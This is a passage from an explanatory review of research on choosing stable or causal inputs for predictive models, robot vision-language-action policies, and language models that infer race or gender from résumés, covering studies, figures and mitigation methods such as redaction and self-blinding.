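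Invariance matters only if a relevant variable is hidden. If the hospital recorded the gene, the best policy would give drug A whenever X₂ + U is positive and would earn 1.13 at every hospital. The right drug for a given patient would be the same everywhere, even if the mix of patients differed between hospitals. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that without hidden variables, pooling all the data and using every input gives the best worst-case result.

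### Testing stability with another policy's records

The records usually come from a policy that used inputs outside the set being tested, which can make a stable set look unstable. Suppose doctors used the marker to choose drugs. Patients with the same blood pressure would then have different chances of getting drug A at hospitals with different test kits. Average outcomes for a given blood pressure would therefore differ between hospitals, even though blood pressure is an invariant set.

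Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the records to imitate a policy that uses only S. Each record gets the weight

π^S(a | x_S) / π⁰(a | x),

where π⁰ is the policy that produced the records and π^S is the one to imitate. If doctors gave drug A to 80% of patients with a high marker, and the imitated policy tosses a coin, those who got drug A have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 20% who got drug B have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This requires that the doctors sometimes chose each drug for every type of patient, and that designers know or can estimate how often.

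The method then predicts the reward from S, using the resampled data pooled across all environments, and tests whether the average prediction error is the same in each environment. Under the method's assumptions, each set S needs to be tested under only one policy, because a set that is invariant under one policy that uses only S is invariant under all such policies.

The full search tests every subset of inputs. It learns the best policy for each subset that passes, estimates each policy's reward, and returns the policy with the highest estimate. If no subset passes, it returns nothing. When there are too many inputs to try every subset, designers can first discard those that don't help to predict the reward. They can also search greedily from the empty set, adding or removing one input at a time. Each step moves to the passing subset with the highest estimated reward or, if none passes,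 to the subset closest to passing.

### Simulations and warfarin

Saengkyongam and colleagues first simulated the two-variable example with several possible actions. They trained one policy on X₂ and another on both inputs, using 10,000 observations from either two or six environments, and measured how far each fell short of the best policy in new environments. The X₂ policy's largest shortfall stayed bounded, while the largest shortfall of the policy using both inputs could grow much larger in environments unlike the training ones.

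In a second simulation, the method had to find the invariant set itself. The test was repeated 500 times with between 1,000 and 81,000 observations. It accepted X₂ at a high rate at every sample size, but accepted the other three sets less often as the sample grew. More environments also made the test better at rejecting unstable sets, even with the same total number of observations. With little data, though, an unstable set can pass because the test is too weak to reject it.

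Their real-world case is warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between patients. The dataset covers 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents and includes each patient's best dose. The policy chooses a low, medium or high dose, and its reward depends on how close the chosen dose is to the patient's best dose. To imitate ordinary records, the researchers simulated past doses from a policy based on body mass index and showed the learner only the reward for the dose given.

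The data didn't identify the continents, so the study sorted the research groups into four clusters by the racial make-up of their patients. It kept the ten most predictive inputs: four demographic, four clinical and two genetic. It then tested three methods on each cluster after training them on the other three clusters. One method chose invariant sets of inputs, one chose the sets with the highest expected reward, and one used all ten inputs.

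All three performed about equally well on every test cluster. The researchers suggest that the clusters may not differ enough for invariance to matter. When they intersected the accepted sets to find causes of the reward, they got the empty set. They could conclude only that race or the genetic factor VKORC1, or both, was probably among the causes.

They then made the task harder by hiding the two genetic inputs and adding an artificial one that depended on them. The strength of that dependence varied between clusters, as it did for the marker in the drug example. The invariant method scored higher than the other two on most test clusters, and nearly as high as a version set to exclude the artificial input. On one cluster the method failed to exclude that input, possibly because the other three clusters were too similar to reveal the instability. So the method helped with doses only after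 the researchers had added an unstable input.

### Sixteen tasks where using everything won

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the most extensive evidence against restricting inputs to causes. Nastl and Hardt collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has natural divisions, or domains, so they could train models in some and test them in others.

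They sorted the inputs by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner:

- A causal input almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- An arguably causal input is either causal or plausibly so, including cases where the influence may run both ways.
- An anti-causal input is almost certainly an effect of the target, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

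For predicting diabetes, with domains defined by race, four of the 25 inputs counted as causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set had 17 inputs, made up of those four and others such as obesity, diet and exercise, which can contribute to diabetes but also change when people with diabetes change how they live. Six inputs were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease. In other tasks the causal share was far smaller, for example five of 7,491 inputs for predicting deaths in hospital.

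Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for causal learning. In all 16 tasks, models that used all inputs had the best accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, up to the margin of error, and models that used the arguably causal inputs came next. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer.

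A stable model might be less accurate overall but lose less accuracy when applied to a new domain. Nastl and Hardt also tested this and found that the drop was significantly smaller with all inputs than with the causal ones in seven tasks. The causal inputs had the smaller drop only when predicting hospital deaths, where the model always predicted the majority answer and so had little accuracy to lose.

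More surprisingly, adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs. On their own, the anti-causal inputs predicted no better than a constant guess inside the training domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new domains.

Choosing the causes by algorithm didn't change the conclusion. Invariant causal prediction returned a non-empty set of inputs in only one of the six tasks it was applied to. The methods designed for causal learning never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

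Nastl and Hardt also trained 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in their sorting could explain the result. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added others, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Every winning subset left out the skill that the question tested, even though it was one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt couldn't explain why leaving it out helped.

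### Why did the extra inputs help?

Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory. In that theory, causal inputs give the best worst-case performance if the data include every direct cause, the target depends on those causes in the same way everywhere, and the other changes can be arbitrarily large. They doubt that data like theirs meet these conditions. Causal effects often vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

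In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined how each input's relationship to the target changed between domains in three of the tasks where causal inputs had done worst. The relationship changed most for many of the inputs labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many of the others. They conclude that either some inputs were mislabelled or hidden confounders were present.

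They also simulated a case in which causal inputs win. The target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r is a list of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. If s stays at 1 in the test, the model with all inputs is more accurate. If s becomes −1, the model with only x is.

The formula also shows when leaving out r is better than using it. Suppose the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited training data, using r adds (1 − s)²|b|² to the average squared error, and leaving it out adds s²|b|². Using every input is therefore better unless the non-causal relationships lose at least half their strength (s ≤ ½). Machlanski and colleagues found little sign of such changes in these datasets.

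This defends the theory better than the practice. Nastl and Hardt assigned causal labels to inputs using research and expert advice, as a careful designer would, and the resulting sets weren't stable. Measuring each input's stability first might have given better sets, but the improvement would then have come from the measurements rather than the causal labels.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the result to hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. In data on food stamps, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives the stamps. Extra inputs help because they carry information about the hidden confounder. In one simulation, the outcome rises with an input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls. Adding an input that reflects the confounder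 improves the predictions.

The table shows average accuracy in new domains for the three sets of inputs on eight of the real datasets. Group DRO trains a model to do better on the group in the data where it performs worst, while IRM and VREx are methods for finding predictors that work equally well in every environment.

| Training method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
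| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did worst with the strictest set of inputs. Going from arguably causal inputs to all inputs mattered much less, and it slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. Most of the loss therefore came from leaving out plausible causes rather than inputs that nobody would call causes. These figures average over randomly chosen training settings, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning.

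The evidence that hidden confounders are responsible is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the inputs, the outcomes and the relationships between them all shifted across environments. A changing confounder would produce this pattern, but so could several separate changes.

Their explanation seems to conflict with that of Saengkyongam and colleagues, who give hidden variables as the reason to drop inputs. The drug example shows how both can be right. Because the gene is hidden, the marker provides useful information about it, but relying on the marker is dangerous if its link to the gene changes. Whether the marker helps or harms overall depends on how much that link changes. In the 16 tasks, the links seem to have mostly held.

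### Average and worst-case performance

Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy under real shifts between groups of people. The theory of invariance concerns the worst environment that could occur, which may be much further from the training data. A method can do well in that environment even if its accuracy under real shifts is ordinary. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that a method that separates causal from anti-causal information had similar average accuracy across domains to its competitors, but the highest accuracy in the worst domain.

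Some recent methods try to balance the two standards. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, score each subset of inputs by

average loss + λ × variance of the loss across environments,

where a larger λ puts more weight on stability. The average has to be in the formula because a model that is equally bad everywhere has no variance. Their method uses a generative model to propose promising subsets, and it treats the results of invariant causal prediction as a hint that the scores can override.

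On 12 datasets, the method beat seven other ways of selecting the same number of inputs. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.725 for predicting bad credit in a German dataset. Invariant causal prediction scored 0.712, and a standard method that ignores environments scored 0.680. The comparison doesn't include a model with all the inputs, so it doesn't show whether selecting inputs helped. The researchers also created the environments themselves, by splitting the data or altering some inputs.

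### With a few samples from the new environment

Designers can sometimes choose their inputs after seeing the new environment. Kostin and colleagues study the case where designers have plenty of data from the old environment and a few labelled examples from the new one. They consider linear models, each trained on a different subset of the inputs that might be stable.

Their procedure splits the new examples into two halves. It trains a fresh model on the first half and discards any old model whose predictions differ too much from the fresh one's, which guards against doing worse than training from scratch. If no old model survives this step, it returns the fresh one. Otherwise, it uses the second half to combine the remaining models, discards those that are far from the combination, and repeats until the list stops shrinking or none are left.

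Whether this works depends on how far apart the candidates' errors are in the new environment. With M candidates and n new examples, the best one must be ahead by roughly

log(M) / n.

For 1,024 candidates and 100 examples, that is about 0.07, ignoring constants. Picking the model with the lowest error on the new examples may need a lead of about √(log(M)/n), or 0.26. Kostin and colleagues prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better than the first figure. If the candidates are closer than that, knowing which subsets might be stable doesn't reliably help.

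When the best old model's lead over the others is large enough, choosing among old models can take far fewer new examples than training from scratch. In favourable cases, the number needed to choose depends on the number of inputs but not on how accurate the model has to be. With ten inputs and a target excess error of 0.01, choosing takes on the order of ten examples, while training from scratch takes on the order of 1,000. Large shifts tend to widen the gaps between the old models' errors, so knowledge of causes is most useful when the new environment is very different. This fits the results from the 16 tasks, where the shifts were mostly mild.

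### From predictions to actions

Most of this evidence concerns predictions, and a change that worsens predictions may not worsen a policy's choices, which depend only on which action is better. Suppose the hidden gene improved recovery equally with either drug. The marker would then help to predict who recovers, and predictions would get worse if its meaning reversed at a new hospital. But the choice of drug wouldn't change, because the marker would carry no information about which drug works better. In the original example, the gene has opposite effects with the two drugs, so the reversal leads to wrong treatments.

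Policies are also harder to check than predictions. A new hospital can compare a prediction with what happened to each patient, but it never learns how a patient would have done on a drug they weren't given. A few new examples therefore provide less information about a policy than about a prediction.

Some researchers still argue for causal inputs without these qualifications. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that a policy based solely on causal predictors is "inherently robust to distribution shifts". They tested an agent on versions of the pole-balancing task with added spurious inputs, and it closed at least 99.8% of the performance gap. But the agent was built to ignore the spurious inputs, so the test shows the benefit of removing the right inputs, not whether comparing environments can identify them. On the original warfarin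 data, which are a closer test of that, the choice of inputs made little difference.

Designers can also keep an unstable input and plan for a limited range of changes. In *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025) give the example of a hospital that prescribes cholesterol-lowering drugs and knows that high cholesterol raises the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but not by exactly how much. They estimate each causal relationship separately in different parts of the data, such as different cities, to get a range for it. They then look for the policy that performs best under the worst combination within those ranges. Designers must know the direct causes of each uncertain variable, and the ranges must include the conditions the policy will meet in use.

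The same reasoning applies to the two drugs. If the test kits at every hospital have γ between 0.5 and 1, the policy that uses the marker scores at least 0.87, so the policy should keep the marker. If γ could be anywhere between −1 and 1, the most the doctor can guarantee is 0.80, by ignoring the marker.

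## Does removing inputs make robots more reliable?

Researchers can directly measure what happens when a robot loses an input, because they can put a pen back on a table and let another policy try the same task. Most of these tests use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations of a task.

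### Removing the robot's position readings

Most robot policies also receive readings of the robot's own position, such as where its hand is and how its joints are bent. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tested what happens without them. They fine-tuned π0, a widely used VLA, on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder, all on a table 80 cm high. They then changed the table's height and gave each version of the policy 30 attempts. The results table shows how many attempts succeeded.

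| Position readings | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Included, with up to 5 cm of random noise in the height | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Included, corrected for the table's height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with wider wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The ordinary policy had tied its movements to the exact hand positions in the demonstrations, which made the height reading a spurious input. Removing the position readings raised average success across the real-robot tasks from 0% to 85% at new heights, and from 6% to 64% under horizontal shifts. Removing them made little difference under familiar conditions. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, π0 succeeded 94.5% of the time without the readings and 93.8% with them.

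The third row suggests that the problem was the reference point, not the information itself. The hand's height above the table means the same thing whether the table is 80 cm or 90 cm high, but the robot measured height from a fixed point.

Zhao and colleagues name two conditions for removing the readings. One is that the policy must output relative movements of the hand, such as "5 cm down", instead of target positions. Suppose the table rises by 10 cm and the hand again starts 5 cm above the pen. The wrist camera records the same image and the right movement is still 5 cm down, but the right target position is 10 cm higher than in any demonstration. Without the readings, policies that output target positions failed in every new location. Policies that output changes in joint angles did too, because the same change moves the hand differently when the arm starts from a different posture.

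The cameras must also show everything the task depends on. With only an overhead camera, the policy without readings succeeded in 13% of attempts after the researchers moved the pen holder by 5 or 10 cm. Adding one ordinary wrist camera raised the success rate to 27%, and two wide-angle wrist cameras raised it to 58%.

Removing the overhead camera then raised success to 100%. With the holder 20 cm away, success rose from 0% to 80%. The overhead view changes whenever objects move, but a wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view stays much the same as in training.

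Work from 2026 supports parts of this result. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) compared versions of its model with and without position readings and found that the readings added at most 1.3 percentage points. It attributes the small gain partly to the use of relative movements. *PALM* (2026) drops the hand's horizontal coordinates, which the policy can infer from images, but keeps the height. Someone who expects tables of different heights might instead drop the height and keep the horizontal coordinates. Another option is to keep the readings but measure them from the start of each attempt. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that such readings can be more robust than absolute ones.

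Researchers still disagree about whether position readings help overall. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) describes the literature as unclear on this question. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) explains that this is partly because systems also differ in their pretraining, data and tests, which affects their results.

### Guiding attention instead of masking the image

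Painting distractors out of a robot's camera image can hide the target or leave unnatural patches, as Song and colleagues found. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, avoid this by using a mask only in training. A small network, which learned from images that people had labelled, predicts which regions matter for the instruction. The VLA still sees the whole image, but its training includes the penalty

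Σᵢ (aᵢ − wᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the share of the VLA's attention that falls on image patch i, and wᵢ is that patch's share of the mask. If the penalty pulls against the imitation objective, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. This happened in more than half of the 20,000 training steps. After training, the robot runs on full images without the mask.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on π0.5, a later model in the π0 family, using eight simulated tasks with three to five irrelevant objects on the table. The method raised average success from 41% to 71% with the extra objects, and from 83% to 88% without them. On five tasks with a real robot arm and unfamiliar distractions, success rose from 27% to 53%.

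The overlap between the policy's attention and the regions people had marked as relevant also increased, from 0.17 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This increase is weaker evidence than the success rates, because the penalty directly trains the policy to increase the overlap.

### Training a policy to ignore a cue

Sometimes the misleading cue is the appearance of the whole scene, so there is no object to mask. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. The angle revealed the task, so a policy could do well in training without using the instruction. When they swapped the angles, π0 never completed the instructed task, and in 99% of trials it attempted the task that matched the angle.

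The remedy, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from the image features. The part of the network that produces those features receives the opposite update, which makes the task harder to identify from them. This keeps the features shifting, so the instruction becomes a more stable indicator of the task. With swapped angles, π0's success rate rose to 48% and it stopped attempting the wrong task. With the original angles, its success rate barely changed, from 70% to 69%.

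A simple classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the image features, so the cue remains and the policy may still use it. With π0.5, scrubbing worked in only two of three training runs, and average success with the original angles fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of scrubbing partly by its results on swapped angles. Designers can't do that if they don't know which cue will mislead the policy.

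With a penalty on all attention to the image, π0 still attempted the wrong task 68% of the time, so the amount of attention an input gets is a poor measure of how much the policy depends on it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, try to separate the task from its appearance. They train one encoder to give the same output for a video clip even when they change its camera angle, background or image quality, and a second encoder to capture only those changes. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few frames. It chooses actions from this prediction and from features of the current image. Training pushes these image features to be unrelated to the second encoder's output.

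In a similar test with swapped angles, this raised success from 0% to 58%. Success stayed at 0% when the policy predicted ordinary video features, so predicting the future wasn't enough by itself.

Kim and colleagues also used LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. Their policy's success rate averaged 69.1% across changes in camera, lighting, background and image noise, compared with 38.2% for a plain imitator trained on the same altered clips. On the original tasks, the two were almost equal, at 81.6% and 82.0%. OpenVLA-OFT, a different VLA without this training, succeeded on 95.3% of the original tasks. It also did better than Kim and colleagues' policy with new backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%), but much worse with new camera positions (10.4% against 68.4%). A strong ordinary model may therefore be the better choice if the camera will not move.

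### When the useful camera changes

A robot crossing a room needs its head camera, while its wrist cameras show only the floor. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) found that objects placed in view of the wrist cameras could still make such a robot stop. Removing those cameras would prevent this, but the robot needs them when it reaches into a shelf.

Their method gives each camera a score for every frame of the demonstrations. The score reflects how much of the camera's view shows objects that matter for the task, divided by the figure for the best camera. If a drinks can fills 4% of the head camera's view and 0.4% of a wrist camera's, the scores are 1 and 0.1. Training then adds two penalties:

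- If a camera scores below 0.2, the policy pays a penalty for changing its action when the researchers corrupt that camera's image.
- If a camera scores above 0.5, the policy pays a penalty for changing its action when they corrupt all the other cameras' images.

On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the method raised success from 30% to 85% when an unfamiliar object was in view. On 36 simulated manipulation skills, which were much harder, it raised success from 9.4% to 16.5% when a useless camera was corrupted. Blanking out sensors at random during training gave only 6.8%, probably because it treats useful and useless sensors alike. The scores depend on designers knowing in advance which objects or contacts matter.

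*Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) restricts images but keeps the position readings. It first trains, without images, the part of the network that produces movements, giving it the hand's intended end position. It then adds images through a narrow channel of 100 learned tokens, which must also predict that position. On LIBERO-Plus, this raised the success rate by 3.9 to 10.7 percentage points across four models. On real robots with new cameras, lighting or distractors, the gain was 13.3 to 16.7 points.

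This seems to be the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues did, but the tests also differed. Zhao and colleagues moved the table and objects, which made the position readings misleading, while Lin and colleagues changed how the scene looked. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a policy with only images may need more training after the background changes. It therefore makes sense to restrict the input that future conditions will disturb.

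### Changing the data instead

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PERTURBOT*, object to weakening an input at all. They argue that a shortcut is an easily read cue that a policy uses in place of the evidence a decision requires, not an unimportant input. For example, whenever an expert reaches for a bowl, the bowl fills the wrist camera's view. A policy can learn to grab whatever fills that view, but it also needs the view to see what the robot's fingers are doing.

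They express this with I(d; e | s), the amount of information that the evidence e adds about the decision d once the shortcut s is known. This amount is close to zero in successful demonstrations, because the instruction to pick up the bowl adds nothing when the bowl already fills the view. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this. The signal in the icy maze looked redundant for the same reason.

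Liu and colleagues therefore change the training data. They use an image editor to add objects to the wrist view, placing them away from the hand's path so that the recorded action is still correct. They also write more detailed instructions and add clips of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

A robot running π0.5 had to put a named object into a named container in 50 real layouts, each with six objects and three containers. The new data raised its success rate from 42% to 84%. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations gave only 48%, and adding random noise and dropout gave 44%.

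A higher success rate doesn't prove that the policy uses the right evidence, since the shortcut and the evidence agree in familiar scenes. Liu and colleagues therefore make two kinds of edit to 100 recorded situations. One kind shouldn't change the action, such as adding an object off to the side. The other should change it by a known amount, such as moving the target. Let R be the policy's average response to the first kind, relative to the size of the correct action, and let S be the share of the required change that it makes in response to the second. Both are limited to between 0 and 1. The score is

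2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

A policy that makes 60% of the required changes and has an unwanted response of 0.2 scores 0.69. A policy that ignores the input entirely has no unwanted response but also makes none of the required changes, so it scores zero. The new data raised π0.5's score on visual edits from 0.28 to 0.62. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided failures in tests of these shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate.

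Zhao and colleagues also compared removing the position readings with collecting new data, and removal worked better in their test. When they kept the readings and recorded demonstrations at table heights from 75 to 84 cm, the policy succeeded in 12% of attempts at new heights, compared with 98% without the readings. But both test heights, 72 and 90 cm, were outside the recorded range, so the result doesn't show how well the readings would work with demonstrations that covered the heights in use.

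New data has to break the particular correlation that causes the problem, so designers must identify that correlation and keep the recorded actions correct. When Liu and colleagues placed the added objects at random, some blocked the hand's path and success fell slightly, to 40%. Removing an input requires no new recordings and guarantees that the policy can't read that input directly.

### Should robots remember more?

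Past observations raise the same choice between removal and retraining. Early driving policies did better when researchers hid the car's past path. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that recent diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, often fail to learn how future actions depend on past ones. This is the opposite of copying past actions too closely.

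One solution keeps a long history and trains the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones. At run time, the policy generates several candidate action sequences and selects one consistent with what the robot has already done. Across six simulated and four real tasks, the method tripled the performance of policies with long histories. It also made training more than ten times faster, because the image encoder trains on short histories first and the rest of the policy then reuses its stored outputs.

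Wen and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they trained simulated robots to discard surplus information about the previous action. Both remedies can be right because the two groups started with policies that had opposite faults. Wen and colleagues' test for policies that copy their own past actions can also help detect policies that rely on them too little. If a policy's past actions predict its next one less well than the expert's do, the policy may be using the past too little.

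*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) aims to extend histories to 80 steps. Any benefit from a longer history could come partly from the number of inputs rather than their content. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* controls for this by pairing each policy that receives past position readings with one that receives the same number of inputs, all copies of the current reading.

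### When the robot needed the missing input

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of π0.5 without the wrist cameras. The table compares it with a version trained the ordinary way and a version trained with their new data.

| Policy | Overall success | Reached for a distractor | Selected the named object | Lifted after grasping nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42% | 68% | 88% | 82% |
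| No wrist cameras | 26% | 12% | 48% | 88% |
| New data | 84% | 20% | 90% | 24% |

Of the three policies, the one without wrist cameras reached for distractors least often, but it also often failed to find the object it was supposed to pick up. Its score for visual edits was 0.16, lower than with ordinary training.

This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose policy did well without position readings only when the cameras supplied the same information. The policy also did badly without wrist cameras. They could remove the overhead camera because the wide wrist cameras showed the whole task, but they might not on a table with nine scattered objects.

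Robots may still need position readings in other settings. *GeoProp* (2026) notes that relative movements help robots work in new places but give them less information about their absolute position. For example, a wrist camera may not show that a joint is close to the end of its range. Zhao and colleagues report that when a two-armed robot uses only one arm for a task, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera occasionally makes the idle arm move.

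A background can also be irrelevant in one task and part of the layout in another, so Kim and colleagues warn against removing such information everywhere. One alternative is to remove an input only at certain moments. Gerigk and colleagues describe AC-VLA, a system that withholds wrist-camera images only while the gripper is closed.

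## Can a language model be kept from using something it has read?

Engineers can delete a robot's height reading because it is a single number, but information about a person's race or gender can be spread throughout a text. If an employer removes the name from a résumé before a language model reads it, the résumé may still list Morehouse College, where most students are Black, or a women's football team. Even the applicant's choice of words may hint at their race or gender.

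Designers can redact an attribute from the text, tell the model to ignore it, or edit the numbers inside the model that represent it. How well each method works depends on how much the model can infer from what is left.

### What can a model infer from a text?

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether language models could infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. They took 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. The models they tested identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with at least 0.911, where 1 is perfect.

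Gemini 3 Flash could identify an applicant's ethnicity from their languages alone. To identify gender, it needed to combine several clues. Its score rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. The clues were strong, and human readers also recognised them, so an average résumé probably reveals less. The clues also affected decisions. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting Chinese or Caucasian applicants tended to rank above those suggesting Malay or Indian applicants with the same qualifications.

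Other clues are much harder to spot. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each paired with 40 names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered words, such as the German words for salesman and saleswoman. A simple classifier could still tell whether the deleted name was male or female in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini's. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. The same method could barely tell whether the name was German or Turkish.

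The profiles contained no information about gender, so the leak came from the model that wrote the résumés. Leaving the name out of its prompt would have prevented the leak, but redacting the finished text didn't.

Models can even identify individuals. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After direct identifiers were removed, an AI agent with web search identified 67% of the users, and 90% of its identifications were correct. These people hadn't tried to hide, so most anonymous users are probably harder to find. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that by December 2026, models could name some authors from a single text without searching the web, though less-known authors were still difficult to identify.

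Models can also guess wrong about an applicant, and a wrong guess can bias a decision as easily as a right one. In a small case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), most of six frontier models confidently misjudged who had written a text because its young author had used a formal style.

### Redacting the text

Redaction keeps the deleted words from the decision-maker, whether a model or a person. In California, prosecutors must make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their program bc2, which uses a language model to make these redactions. It missed something the law covers in 3.3% of reports, while a general privacy filter from OpenAI missed at least one name in 66.6%. Prosecutors used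 bc2 in more than 119,000 cases in 2025.

Walia and colleagues then measured how well a statistical model could predict race from the remaining information. The score is the chance that the model correctly ranks a White and a non-White person arrested in the same county, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| Report with the redactions the law requires | 0.702 |
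| Report with locations and more physical details removed too | 0.627 |
| Only the county's demographics, the alleged offence and the report's structure | 0.529 |

The extra redactions close 43% of the gap between the second row and the last. The scores were calculated as if the redaction missed nothing, using a language model's ratings of the clues in each report. Experienced prosecutors might do better or worse.

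Walia and colleagues don't recommend removing everything that correlates with race. A victim's words in African-American Vernacular English may be a clue to the victim's race, but a prosecutor may need the exact quotation to judge the case.

Redaction tools are worst at hiding information that a text only implies. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 tools on invented texts about people with realistic combinations of attributes, then tested whether a language model could still identify each person. A person counted as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough details to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people in the US.

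Without redaction, the model identified nearly everyone whose details the text stated outright. Redaction lowered this to 44% on average when the text gave the details in a standard form and 69% when it gave them in an unusual form. When the text only implied the details, redaction lowered the rate only slightly, from 32% to 28%.

Another tool rewrites a text repeatedly, using a language model's guesses to find what still needs hiding. Redaction like this works much better when designers know what to look for. The tool cut the identification rate for plainly stated details to 2% when it was given all 15 attributes to hide, but the rate was 44% when it was given only five of them.

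*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) audited a CV-sorting tool that failed to detect any name with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". Swapping names changed scores by only about 0.6 points out of 100. Masking affiliations, which the tool deliberately left in, had about twice that effect, even though the institutions were invented and had no real prestige.

### Telling the model to ignore it

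An instruction to ignore information leaves it in the input and relies on the model not to use it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve someone's loan. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blind version that mentioned neither.

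They measured each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The table shows the average distance from the blind answer.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 1.34 is enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79%. The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, partly because both models became more likely to say "yes" when told to ignore race and gender.

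Christian and Mazor had more success when they let a model consult a fresh copy of itself that saw only a redacted question. The model usually adopted the copy's answer, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. But this method is a form of redaction, and it fails if the model redacts badly. When Qwen wrote its own questions to the copy, most still contained gendered pronouns.

Asking a model to explain its decision isn't a reliable remedy either. In the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew slightly when models had to give reasons, though it shrank for some models.

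### Removing a direction from the model's activations

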